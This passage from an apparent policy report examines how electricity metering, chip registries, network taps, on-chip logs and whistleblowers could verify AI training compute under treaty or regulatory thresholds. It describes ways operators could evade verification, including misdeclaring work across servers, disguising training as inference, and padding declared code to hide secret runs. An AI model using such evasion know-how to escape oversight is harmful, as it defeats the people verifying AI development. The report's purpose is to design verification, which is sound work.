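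They also consider estimating operations directly from power, which creates a loophole if the verifier doesn't know which work ran where. For example, one server might use the same power to perform either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while a second server uses that same power to perform either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could give each server the job it does faster and perform 400 operations, but declare only 100 of each job. To prevent this, the verifier could require declarations to match an efficient division of the work between the servers.

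Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical of using power measurements to recognize training, because a state could accept a 20% slowdown to make its training look like inference. They think the measurements would work better if an inspector first read the code of an approved job while recording its power use, then watched for departures from that record. The operator would have to show its code again after any major software change. Kimpson's H200 test used reference recordings in a similar way.

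One advantage of metering is that it is available now. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and found that governments could already deploy nine of them, including coarse power monitoring, at least in a basic form. Counting operations on the chip and producing cryptographic proof of training both still need research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. The draft lists power measurements as one way to check declared sites, alongside inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-running computations.

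Scher and colleagues also consider power monitoring very useful for foreign verifiers trying to find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for domestic authorities, which can also demand sales records. They give it no value for finding clusters of 1,000 or fewer.

The draft's limits are so low that they would be hard to check with a power meter. At the rate for an ordinary H100 data center, 10^24 FLOP takes 0.84 GWh, and 10^22 takes about 8,400 kWh, less than an average American home uses in a year. The energy balance for the 100 MW site could miss about 0.8 GWh in a month, nearly as much as the 10^24 FLOP run uses, so meter errors could almost hide a forbidden run.

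If verifiers can't establish what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off. Metering is very good at confirming that they are off. Ten thousand idle H100s in servers like Brookhaven's would still draw about 2.3 MW, while servers without power draw nothing. The check works best if no other computers share the supply.

### What the other methods contribute

| Method | Gap in metering it fills | Gap metering fills for it |
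|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips turned the energy into operations | Whether the registered chips were running |
| Cloud usage records | How much of a building's computing each customer used | Whether the provider's records fit the building's total |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the declared work is genuine | Whether the chips also did other work |
| Network monitoring | Whether chips were working together, as in training | Whether chips were busy without using the monitored network |
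| On-chip logging | Operations, number format and clock speed | Whether chips were busy while their logs were blank |
| Whistleblowers | False labels, hidden wiring and undeclared sites | Evidence when everyone involved keeps quiet |

Under the draft agreement, each state would register its larger clusters within 120 days, listing the type, number and location of the chips. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A registry misses undeclared chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. A meter could expose some of these chips if the owner put them in a declared building. For example, a hall with 1,000 registered H100s should draw about 1 MW of IT power, so a reading of 3 MW would need an explanation.

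Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer buys. Software can also use power, network traffic and chip activity to classify the work, and Ansari cites 95% accuracy at identifying AI training across ten model designs. That result comes from a cooperative setting, and no one has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. Meters would not help if a customer split a run among several providers, so a regulator would have to combine the providers' records.

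Re-running requires the operator to save its code, data and copies of the model from different stages of training. An operator could forge these records, but the known methods become much harder if the operator must start training from random values, process the data in a random order and show that each saved model fits its most recent training data especially well. It is harder to stop an operator from exaggerating its declared work. The operator could add useless calculations to its declared code, never run them, and use the chip-hours they appear to account for on secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the code with compilers and AI models, but consider this attack one of the harder ones to counter.

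Network taps record a sample of the data moving between servers, which the verifier compares with what the declared work should produce. Tapping every link would require redesigning hardware beside the chips or in the same package, and the verifier would need the keys to any encrypted traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option, which is to arrange chips in groups of about 128 with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The slow connections can carry text but are too slow for the updates that chips exchange in large-scale training. Inspectors and cameras could check the cables without seeing any code. However, Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, so this barrier may not last.

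Logs from the chips would give the most detail, if the verifier could trust them. Each chip would sign a record of what it ran, and secure startup software would stop the operator from deleting the record. Existing security features are not good enough for this. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. If a flaw can't be repaired, the owner has to replace the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

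Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and large projects involve many people who could report a violation. Meta, for example, listed 529 contributors to Llama 3. To protect informants, a verifier could require relevant employees to visit its office regularly, each for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out. A small, loyal team might still keep a secret, and such teams will become easier to assemble as AI takes over more of the engineering.

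### A regulator checking a cooperative company

Suppose the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example belong to a European company. The company declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the AI Act's threshold, and the regulator wants to know whether the true figure could be 1.2 × 10^25. The higher figure would require 47% utilisation instead of 31%. Both rates are ordinary, and the IT equipment would use about 7.2 GWh in either case, so the regulator could not tell from a meter which figure was true.

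The regulator could probably estimate the run's compute from the company's chip counters. In the Nvidia study of large jobs, such counters were within five percentage points of reported utilisation on average. A reading of 31%, with an error of five points either way, would put the run between 6.7 and 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, before the regulator subtracted any recomputation.

The meter would show whether the company had left chips or days out of its declaration. If it had declared only 20 of the 30 days, the readings would include 2.4 GWh of IT energy that the declaration didn't account for. The regulator could start with the company's existing meters, compare their readings with the utility's bill, and send an engineer to trace the cables if the figures disagreed.

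Resolving a false alarm would take both sides some letters and a few days of work, so the regulator could reasonably follow up on small discrepancies. In simulations, the daily test for the rhythm of training raised a false alarm at an honest operator's site only about once every 22 months.

Metering would mainly make it harder for a company to leave something out when it shares evidence of its training compute. The company's code, job records and chip counters are better evidence than a meter reading, but they all come from the company, so an outside check on electricity use is still useful.

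### Rival states checking each other

If rival states used metering, the verifier would worry about tampering, and the operator would worry that the meter could spy on the site or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues recommend a simple, published design that both sides have examined. The operator could scan the meters and take apart a random sample, while the verifier used seals and inspections to detect tampering. The meters would stay off the internet, and inspectors would read them on site under supervision.

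Access to code would be harder to negotiate. The verifier could re-run declared work in a jointly guarded computing center. The verifier would supply and secure the chips, and the operator would control what information left the building. For military and intelligence sites, the draft agreement allows more automated monitoring and less physical access. States might refuse to sign without this exception, but those sites are an obvious place to hide a training run. If power readings were the main evidence left, they would be too weak to rule out a hidden run.

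False alarms would be much more dangerous than in the domestic case. An accusation could lead to sanctions or destroy the agreement, and the draft also allows states to disrupt a project they believe is building superintelligence. If the states monitored 500 sites with the same daily test, they could expect about 270 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce that number, but would also make the test more likely to miss the kind of secret project the agreement is meant to prevent.

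Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm in steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. The verifier could then demand more intrusive checks at the suspect site or a temporary shutdown, and eventually impose partial penalties. Even so, an honest state might have to reveal sensitive work to show that it had complied, and a dishonest state could run harmless jobs that trigger alarms until inspectors stopped taking the alarms seriously.

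### Objections to metering

Companies and governments can reasonably object that meters expose secrets. Monthly totals reveal little beyond a site's capacity, which satellite images can also show, but a detailed power trace could show when a large training run starts, stops or fails. Very fast sensors beside the chips pose a more serious risk, because attackers can use tiny changes in power to extract secrets from a chip's protected areas, which might include the keys that protect a model.

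The best way to protect secrets is to collect no more detail than the test needs. The building-level detector, for example, needs only two readings a second. The raw readings could also stay on site, with only the result of an agreed test shared. That would protect most commercial secrets, but a state hiding a military project might still refuse metering.

The cost of retrofitting depends on where the meters go. A site with 100,000 H100s might need only a few meters at the grid connection. Metering every rack would take about 3,100 meters, assuming four servers per rack, and metering every server would take 12,500. Metering every chip would take 100,000 sensors and might require changes inside the servers, between the chips and their power supplies. Rack or server meters seem the better compromise for most declared sites, because they can show which machines are busy without requiring changes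 inside them. For new sites, governments could issue design guidelines that make data centers easier to inspect, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities.

### Objections to compute thresholds

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed threshold even if verifiers could measure training compute perfectly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three years. The electricity needed to train it on H100s would fall from 8.4 GWh to about 0.3 GWh, well within what the meters at the 100 MW site could miss in a month.

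How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most capable models, as in the EU, can rise as developers use more compute, and larger runs are easier to meter. But if a treaty is meant to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, its threshold has to fall.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could still control declared sites as the threshold falls, because they can monitor each chip and cut its power if necessary. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Their argument is persuasive for shutdowns, but an energy balance for a whole site has a fixed margin of error, so it would stop being useful much sooner.

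The draft agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, a restriction that metering could not verify. Baker and colleagues accept that limits on compute can't hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

Thresholds also miss some of the ways developers now improve their models. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Another is letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. The draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, but it doesn't limit their use. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would be more invasive and that it is much harder to verify that nobody is using an existing model dangerously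 than that nobody is training a new one.

Reinforcement learning creates problems for metering too. Much of the electricity goes into generating the model's attempts, which is inference, so the rhythm of training in the power draw may be weaker or less regular. Reinforcement learning also makes re-running the training a less reliable check. Because the model generates its own data as it learns, the verifier can't use one of the main defenses against forged records, which is to require a random order for the data.

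Metering could still be useful if governments replaced training thresholds with limits on total computing power. To enforce a cap on how much computing power a company or state may own, a verifier could use meters to check that a declared site stayed below, say, 10 MW, without estimating utilisation or separating training from inference. But such a cap would also restrict harmless uses, and governments would have to lower the power limit as chips became more efficient.
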